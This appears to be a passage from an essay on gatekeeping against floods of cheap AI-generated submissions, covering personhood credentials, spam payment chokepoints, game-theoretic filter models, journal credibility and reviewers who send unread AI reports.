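Personhood credentials, which Adler, Hitzig and colleagues described in 2024, are meant to limit accounts without revealing names. A person proves to an issuer, perhaps a government office, that she is real and doesn't already have a credential. The issuer puts a secret code on her phone. When she sends a story to a magazine, her phone produces a mathematical proof that it holds a valid code, along with a pseudonym that works only at that magazine. The magazine can see that two stories have already come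 from that pseudonym this month, but can't learn her name or what she has sent elsewhere.

The issuer still has to ensure that nobody enrols twice. World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, does this by scanning people's irises. Kenya suspended the scanning in 2023 and Spain's data protection authority did so in 2024, both because of concerns about personal data. An issuer could check official documents instead, but this would exclude people who have none, and some people would have good reason not to trust their government as an issuer. If a magazine accepts only one issuer, that issuer can also shut a person out by refusing or cancelling their credential.

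A credential shows that a real person is behind an account, but not who wrote the text. People can also rent out their credentials. If a spammer pays $5 a month for a credential that allows two submissions, each submission costs him $2.50. That is far too much for pill advertisements but might be worthwhile for a fraudulent grant application. Credentials also wouldn't help much when a flood comes from many real people who each send one thing, such as hundreds of applicants for the same job.

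### Cutting off the money

Some floods depend on a service that only a few companies provide. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for such a service in the spam trade in *Click Trajectories* (2011). They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam in 2010, followed the links to shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, and placed more than 100 orders to see who handled each step of a sale.

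Spammers could easily replace most of what they used. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains, but spammers could register a new one elsewhere for as little as $1. Web hosting was also cheap and plentiful. But the 76 purchases with usable payment records went through only 13 banks, and three banks handled payments for over 95% of the advertised goods, weighted by the volume of spam. The 95% figure assumes that all shops of the same brand used the same bank, which was true of nearly all the purchases.

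A shop that loses its bank needs another one willing to take risky customers, and opening an account takes days or weeks. Over another four months of orders, the researchers found that many shops had changed banks, but they saw only one new bank.

Trademark owners and card networks then began to use this weakness. An investigator would buy something from a shop, see which bank received the money and complain to Visa or Mastercard, which could fine the bank if it kept the shop as a customer. In a follow-up study in 2012, McCoy and colleagues found that quick and persistent complaints could do serious damage. Some sellers of pirated software could no longer take cards. Others found new banks, or began to screen their customers to keep out investigators, which also drove away some real buyers. The complaints worked without any improvement in filters, and they reduced r, the term in the sender's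 condition for the share of readers who end up buying.

The same power can hurt legal businesses. In July 2025, payment companies pressured the game stores Steam and itch.io into removing or hiding many adult games, including many legal ones. The games' developers had no contract with the card networks and no obvious place to appeal.

Many of the newer floods have no such choke point. Researchers who post too many papers want promotions, which thousands of universities award separately. Job applicants want the job, and people who send invented comments to a government agency want a different rule. Clarkesworld pays for its stories itself and already refuses to buy machine-written ones. The curl project could remove the reward because it was the one paying it, but a magazine that stopped paying for stories would lose its real authors.

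Companies that sell AI models would have trouble limiting the flood. They can't easily tell an honest cover letter from one of 2,000 mass-produced ones, because the requests are much the same. People can also run downloadable models on their own computers, where no company monitors their use.

### The honest senders who never apply

These methods let an institution rely less on its classifier, but the fee or rule then excludes some people itself. In the earlier example, 100 genuine and 9,900 junk items reached a filter that misclassified 1% of each, and only half of what it let through was genuine. Suppose a small fee drives away 90% of the junk and 10% of the genuine senders. The same filter now lets through about 89 genuine items and 10 pieces of junk, so nine in ten are genuine. The blocked pile shrinks from 9,802 items to 981, which a person might be able to check.

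The filter still wrongly blocks about one honest sender, while the fee has kept out ten. Those ten aren't among the blocked senders because they never sent anything. Clarke can find his program's mistakes by reading what it diverts, but he couldn't find a writer who saw a fee and gave up. To learn whom its fee or endorsement rule keeps out, an institution has to compare the people who submit before and after the change, for example by country or publication history.

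## Where can the contest settle?

Filters, fees and limits all lead senders to change their methods, and gatekeepers then have to respond. The contest can settle only at an equilibrium, a state in which neither side would gain by being the only one to change. Computer scientists were modelling spam as a game by 2004, and in 2026 economists published similar models of journals that receive floods of AI-written papers.

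### Spam as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) sets up a game between a filter's owner and a spammer. The owner chooses a classifier, and the spammer alters his messages to get them past it. In the simplest version, he can add words but not remove any. He loses 1 point for each word he adds and gains 20 for each spam delivered, so he will add up to 20 words. The owner gains 1 point for every message the filter classifies correctly, loses 1 for every spam it lets through, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for every legitimate message it blocks.

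The researchers tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams from a linguistics mailing list. With the penalty for blocking legitimate mail set at 10, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 spams. Once the spammer added the most innocent-looking words, it missed all 481. The owner then switched to a filter that calculated the probability that a spammer had produced each message by disguising another with as little effort as possible. This filter missed 93 spams and blocked no legitimate mail, while the ordinary filter had blocked two legitimate messages. A spammer who disguises everything stops sending undisguised spam, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is probably legitimate.

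The test favoured the filter, because its owner knew the spammer's costs and exactly how he would choose his words. When the researchers let the game continue, it never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Words that the spammer added in one round began to look suspicious, so he dropped them, and then they looked innocent again. Real spammers may have rotated their tricks in much the same way.

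In *A Game Theoretic Model of Spam E-Mailing*, Androutsopoulos, Magirou and Vassilakis (2005) modelled spammers and email users as two opposing communities to predict which strategies each would eventually adopt. In *A Game-Theoretic Investigation*, Vassilakis, Androutsopoulos and Magirou (2007) added human-verification tests and concluded that making them widely available would reduce spam. The real benefit was probably smaller, since spammers could pay people to solve the tests.

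### An example in which some junk survives

A simple game shows why junk can persist even when checking always works. Suppose a charity offers grants of $200 and receives 900 genuine applications a month. Checking an application costs $20 and always reveals whether it is fake. A fraudster spends $40 worth of time on each fake and gets $200 if the charity pays without checking.

Fakes are profitable if more than 20% of applications go unchecked. Checking is worthwhile for the charity if more than 10% of applications are fake, because a check costs $20, which is 10% of $200. In equilibrium, the charity receives 100 fakes among 1,000 applications and checks 800 applications at random. It catches 80 of the fakes and pays the other 20. If there were fewer fakes, checking would cost more than it saved, so the charity would check less and fakes would become profitable again. The charity would check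 everything if there were more, and the fraudsters would lose money.

Suppose AI cuts the cost of a fake to $4. Fakes are then profitable if more than 2% of applications go unchecked, so the charity has to check 980 applications. It still receives 100 fakes but pays only two, so the main effect of cheaper faking is more work for the charity's staff. Reducing the cost of checking would reduce the number of fakes. If a check cost $5, checking would be worthwhile whenever more than 2.5% of applications were fake, and only about 23 fakes a month would arrive.

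This balance depends on having enough staff. If they can check only 800 applications a month, a fifth of the 1,000 go unchecked, and each $4 fake earns $40 on average, which attracts more fakes. At 2,000 applications, 60% go unchecked and the average fake earns $120, so fakes become more profitable as more arrive. The charity then has to turn applications away unread, limit how many it accepts or close the scheme.

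The charity would also do better if it could commit in advance to how much it checks. When fakes cost $40, checks and stolen grants cost the charity $20,000 a month in equilibrium. If it could commit to checking 81% of applications whatever happened, nobody would send fakes, and checking 729 genuine applications would cost $14,580. But once the fakes stopped, every check would seem like a waste of money, and the charity would be tempted to check less.

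### Rules that applicants can prepare for

Spam filters mostly react to spammers, but a university or a journal usually announces its criteria first. Research on strategic classification studies how people change their behaviour to suit announced criteria. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) cites a 2016 paper by Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters as an example.

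Suppose a scholarship is meant for applicants whose ability merits a score of at least 60. Winning is worth $100 to each applicant, and coaching raises a score at $10 per point. If the threshold is 60, anyone who merits at least 50 will buy whatever points they lack. If the threshold rises to 70, only applicants who merit at least 60 can reach it for $100 or less. But an applicant who merits 62 now has to spend $80 on coaching to win a scholarship they already deserved. If AI cuts the price to $1 per point, applicants can profitably add up to 100 points, and no threshold separates deserving applicants from the rest.

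### When secrecy helps

Secrecy helps the gatekeeper most when knowing the rule is enough to evade it. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' experiment knew how much weight the filter gave each word. Without that knowledge, he would have had to guess which words to add. Secrecy matters much less when the filter checks a feature that is hard to fake, such as an email's digital signature.

Secrecy also protects the rule only until senders work it out. If a threshold is one of 1,024 possible scores and a sender can control his own score, ten tests are enough to find it, because each test halves the remaining range. A spammer can run ten tests on his own accounts in an afternoon, but a scholarship applicant gets only one answer a year. If she merits a score of 62 and doesn't know the threshold has risen to 70, she buys no coaching and is rejected, while a coaching firm that has seen a hundred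 results can tell its clients what score they need.

Secrecy can therefore do more harm to honest people who apply only once than to the repeat senders it is meant to stop. Rejected people also can't point out that a rule is faulty if they don't know what it is. Sometimes a gatekeeper can disclose much more. The charity can announce that it checks a random 80% of applications, as long as nobody can predict which ones. A fraudster gains nothing from knowing the percentage, and honest applicants know how the charity treats them.

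### Who gets read when writing is free?

In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) considers readers who can ignore a paper, check it or trust it without checking. Kuhle defines an author's reputation as the probability that one of their papers is correct. In Kuhle's example, a reader gains 1 from using a correct paper and loses 2 from using a wrong one. Readers ignore a paper if the expected gain from its being correct is less than the effort of checking it, and trust it if the expected loss from an error is less than that effort.

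| Cost of checking a paper | Readers ignore authors with a reputation below | Readers trust authors with a reputation of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 70% |
| 0.67 | 67% | 67% |

Checking a paper takes attention, which becomes more valuable as more papers compete for the same readers. As writing takes less effort, readers ignore more newcomers and trust more established authors without checking their papers. When writing takes no effort, readers check almost none of the papers and decide whether to use one by its author's reputation alone. For a journal, ignoring a paper means rejecting it without review, and trusting it means accepting it on the author's name.

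Kuhle cites a 2022 experiment in which referees saw the same paper under different names. When only its junior co-author was named, 65% recommended rejection. With no name on it the figure was 48%, and with only the other co-author, a Nobel laureate, it was 23%. The experiment shows that referees rely on reputation, but it predates the AI-generated flood, so it doesn't show that AI has made them do so more.

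The model assumes that total attention for checking is fixed, that checking always reveals errors, and that reputations don't change. The effect reverses if AI cuts the time needed to check a paper proportionally faster than the effort needed to write one. Readers then check more authors, including less well-known ones. Some kinds of checking are getting easier. For example, Bichler and Gopal published some of their algebra in a form that a computer can verify. Checking whether a result matters is much harder to automate.

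### When AI's mistakes win the vote

Readers with too many papers to read can ask an AI to summarise them. Kuhle assumes the summary reports the majority view on a yes-or-no question. Some authors work independently. Others adopt the same AI's answer, so their papers are all right or all wrong together.

Suppose there are 100 papers, independent authors are right 80% of the time, and 40 papers copy the AI. If the AI is wrong, the 60 independent papers contribute 48 correct answers and 12 wrong ones. The 40 copies bring the wrong answers to 52, so the summary repeats the AI's mistake. With 35 copies, there would be 52 correct answers and the summary would be right. In general, if independent authors are right with probability q, the summary repeats the AI's errors once the share of papers that copy it exceeds 1 − 1/(2q), or 37.5% in this example.

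An AI referee that favours papers agreeing with it lowers this limit. If it accepts only half of the papers that disagree with it, the limit falls from 37.5% to about 17%. If it accepts fewer than a quarter, the summary repeats the AI even if nobody copied it. Kuhle proposes basing summaries on unrefereed preprints. arXiv's rule that computer science review articles must first pass peer review works against this.

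The model's AI referee is equally likely to accept a dissenting paper whether the paper is right or wrong. A referee that could check the evidence would do less harm. The model includes only papers that copy an AI's conclusions in the problem, not papers whose authors used a chatbot for their English. Using several AIs may help less than hoped. Kuhle cites a study of more than 350 language models which found that, on one leaderboard, two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong.

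### How cheap polish can make a journal harmful

Bichler and Gopal divide an author's effort between presentation and substance, the work that determines what a paper establishes. They compare a journal with a platform that runs the same automated technical checks but has no reviewers to judge a paper's importance. The journal's reviewers reward substance but may also reward polished presentation.

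In the simplest version, an author's substantive work is proportional to

κA − ρB

A is the reward for substantive work, B is the reward for polish, κ is the cost of polish, and ρ measures how much polishing hinders substantive work. If the journal adds 1 to A and t to B, substantive work changes in proportion to κ − ρt, so it increases only if t is below κ/ρ.

Suppose reviewers value a unit of polish at 0.8 of a unit of substance and ρ is 0.5. When κ is 1, κ − ρt is 0.6 and the journal encourages research. If AI makes polish easier and lowers κ to 0.3, κ − ρt falls to −0.1. Authors then spend so much time on polish that they do less research than they would for the platform, even though the reviewers haven't changed.

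Reviewers still have reason to reward polish once everyone can easily produce it, because among genuine papers, more capable authors produce more of both polish and substance. In one of Bichler and Gopal's examples, the cost of polish falls from 0.005 to 0.004. The weight on polish that best predicts substance then rises from 0.28 to 0.46, while the highest harmless weight falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Authors go from doing about 6% more substantive work for the journal than for the platform to doing about 2% less. Bichler and Gopal chose these numbers to show that such a reversal is possible, and they don't think it is typical.

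They are more confident that committing to ignore polish becomes more valuable to a journal as polish gets easier to produce. In another example, the gain in substantive work from this commitment grows about a hundredfold as the cost of polish falls from 2 to 0.3. The journal gives up a useful clue, but this matters less if reviewers read carefully. In practice, a review form could require reviewers to state a paper's contribution and evidence before they recommend a decision. However, if polished junk becomes common enough, polish becomes a sign of junk, and reviewers who learn to mark it down can do better than those who ignore it.

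Bichler and Gopal also analysed 150,634 reviews from the ICLR conference, where reviewers score soundness, presentation and contribution separately. In 2024 and 2025, an extra point for presentation was associated with an overall rating about 0.2 standard deviations higher, roughly two fifths of the increase associated with an extra point for contribution. Some of this association may arise because clear writing helps reviewers judge the research, or because reviewers who like a paper raise all its scores.

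The argument's main weakness is that it depends on polishing taking time away from research. If a chatbot polishes a paper in seconds, ρ also falls towards zero, and easier polishing no longer reduces substantive work. Bichler and Gopal acknowledge this, and the effect may be small for many authors who use chatbots.

### How a journal's credibility can collapse

Acceptance by a journal is valuable to an author only if most of the papers the journal accepts are good. Bichler and Gopal measure a journal's credibility as the share of its accepted papers that make a genuine contribution. Junk submissions lower that credibility and lengthen the wait for a decision. Some good authors then leave, which lowers credibility further.

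Their numerical example shows what happens as junk increases. The figures are per 100 genuine papers that authors could submit.

| Junk papers | Genuine papers the journal can sustain | The journal collapses if genuine papers fall below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97 | 1 |
| 40 | 73 | 7 |
| Just under 68 | 29 | 29 |
| Over 68 | 0 | Always collapses |

As the number of junk papers rises to 68, the journal loses genuine papers gradually. A little more junk then drives away all the remaining authors, and cutting the junk back to 40 papers doesn't bring them back. The journal could again sustain 73 genuine papers at that level, but only if authors submitted at least seven at about the same time, because an author who returns alone joins a journal whose acceptances are no evidence of quality.

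The harm may be hard to see in the journal's published papers. Long delays first drive away the weaker genuine authors, so the average genuine paper can improve while the total amount of good research falls.

The example is pessimistic because its reviewers accept junk as often as genuine work. If reviewers never accepted junk, this trap wouldn't exist, although delays would still discourage authors. Editors at Organization Science rejected most of the papers with a lot of AI text, so they seem to keep out much of the flood. The model also has only one journal, with fixed reviewing capacity. If there were several, some authors who left one would move to another, and science would lose less.

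### Reviewers who only appear to review

Reviewers can also respond to AI in ways that weaken a journal. In *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026), each potential reviewer can decline, read the paper properly, or submit an AI-written report without evaluating the paper. Reading takes more effort for some reviewers than others. A plausible report earns credit with the editor, and better AI makes sham reports more plausible.

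People who don't want to read a paper decline to review it until AI reaches a certain level of capability, after which they accept and send a sham report. In Hakobyan's example, everybody then accepts, but only one reviewer in eight reads the paper. The conscientious reviewers still work as before, and the editor receives more reports, but these contain less information on average.

Up to this point, Hakobyan advises editors to accept fewer papers, which improves selection and discourages wasteful polishing. Beyond it, the advice is to look for sham reports and accept more papers. Suppose 10 of 80 reports are real and the editor detects half of the sham ones. The real reports are now 10 of the remaining 45, so careful readers have more influence, and polish that impresses them becomes more valuable. Authors polish more and end up worse off, which the editor makes up for by accepting a larger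 share of their papers.

This advice depends on Hakobyan's requirement that a reform must not leave authors worse off, which is a judgment about what authors will tolerate. Reviewers in the model also don't anticipate being caught. At ICML, reviewers who break the AI ban could have their own papers rejected, which gives future reviewers a reason to do the work or decline. The model also treats sham reports as pure noise, but in the AAAI trial people rated AI reviews above human ones on most questions. A reviewer who submits a good AI review without reading the paper may do less harm than the model implies, though the journal would still be delegating a judgment to AI without knowing it.

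Hakobyan also assumes that authors use AI only for polish, but Bichler and Gopal cite an experiment in which AI agents produced 936 studies. In blind comparisons, these studies scored higher than recent human preprints on experimental rigour but lower on novelty and significance. Some AI-heavy papers therefore deserve a careful reading.

### Five ways it can end

The models and the institutions described so far suggest five states in which the contest can settle.

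| End state | When it can last | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered open channel | The filter keeps junk bearable, most mistakes do little harm and senders can try again | Email |
| Closed circle of trusted senders | Checking strangers costs too much, and known senders supply enough good work | Software projects that use Vouch |
| Paid or rationed access | The institution can charge senders or tell them apart, and the price or limit makes mass submission unattractive | arXiv's limit of two submissions a month |
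| Nominal human review | Law or custom calls for human approval, reviewers lack time and few people notice the mistakes | British employers that wrongly believed their managers were deciding |
| Abandonment | Handling the junk costs more than the channel is worth, or honest senders leave | curl's bug bounty, although curl still accepts reports |

An institution can combine several of these. arXiv limits submissions, asks newcomers for an endorsement and still has moderators.

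### What selects among them

Ease of verification matters most for keeping a channel open to strangers. In the charity example, easier checks reduced the number of fakes, and in Kuhle's model they help unknown authors get read. curl can accept reports from anyone because a maintainer can try to reproduce the bug. When checking is slow, as with a paper's importance or a job applicant's character, gatekeepers rely more on reputation, prices or a filter's estimate.

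The harm done by a wrongful rejection affects how much junk a gatekeeper will tolerate. When Dalvi and colleagues raised the penalty for blocking a legitimate message from 10 to 1,000, the filter designed to account for the spammer's tricks missed 164 spams instead of 93. A gatekeeper who suffers the harm will let more through and then need more reviewers or a limit on submissions. If the harm falls on the people rejected, the gatekeeper loses little by using strict filters or closed circles. Courts can't use either for most claims, because access is a right. If their workload outgrows their judges' time, the main danger is that judges will review cases in name only.

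Competition among gatekeepers makes mistakes less harmful only if the gatekeepers judge differently. Suppose five magazines each wrongly reject 20% of good stories. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject the same good story only about once in 3,000 times. If they all use the same filter with the same settings, that happens 20% of the time. Competition can also shift the flood from one gatekeeper to another. Reshef and Solan (2005), in *The Effect of Filters on Spam Mail*, found that better filters can increase the total amount of spam, so users who keep their old filters may receive more of it. Raising the cost of sending always reduced the total in their model, which is an argument for fees where honest senders can afford them.

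The outcome also depends on whether somebody who can complain sees the errors. Political fundraisers noticed missing donations, put pressure on Google and got a separate route past the spam filter. A rejected job applicant can't tell from the rejection whether a manager read the application, so nominal review can continue for years. If errors are visible and appeals work, a gatekeeper has to spend more time on review or admit that it can't handle the volume.

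### Which states are hard to leave?

Paid or rationed access is probably the easiest outcome to reverse. arXiv can raise its limit for the next month and see how many more papers arrive. An institution that comes to depend on fees would find it harder to drop them.

The filter on an open channel is easy to adjust but hard to remove. An email provider can change a threshold in minutes, but if it switched the filter off, spam would make its service nearly unusable. It can't easily replace the software with people either, because there has long been too much email for people to screen.

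Closed circles can stay closed because newcomers need a reputation before anyone reads their work, and they can't earn one until someone does. Kuhle's model also implies that readers stop checking the people they trust most, so they may be slow to notice when a trusted author gets careless. A project can keep the circle open by reserving some reviewing time for strangers, chosen at random if necessary, but that leaves less time for work that is more likely to be good.

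Abandonment is hard to reverse when authors have left because they no longer value acceptance. As in Bichler and Gopal's example, a journal has to attract many of them back at once, perhaps by persuading a group of respected researchers to submit together. A gatekeeper who closed a channel that people still value can revive it much more easily. Clarkesworld, for example, reopened within weeks and submissions resumed.

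Nominal review may be the hardest state to leave, because the people who could end it have reasons not to. Reviewers save time, and managers can report that a person approved every decision. In Hakobyan's model, even authors are better off when reviewers stop reading, because they no longer have to compete so hard on polish. The editor loses, but can't easily see how many reports come from reviewers who read the paper. If an institution has also cut its reviewing staff because the work seemed to be getting done, restoring real review means hiring and training people again. The institution would have to justify that expense with evidence of mistakes, and its own records don't contain any.
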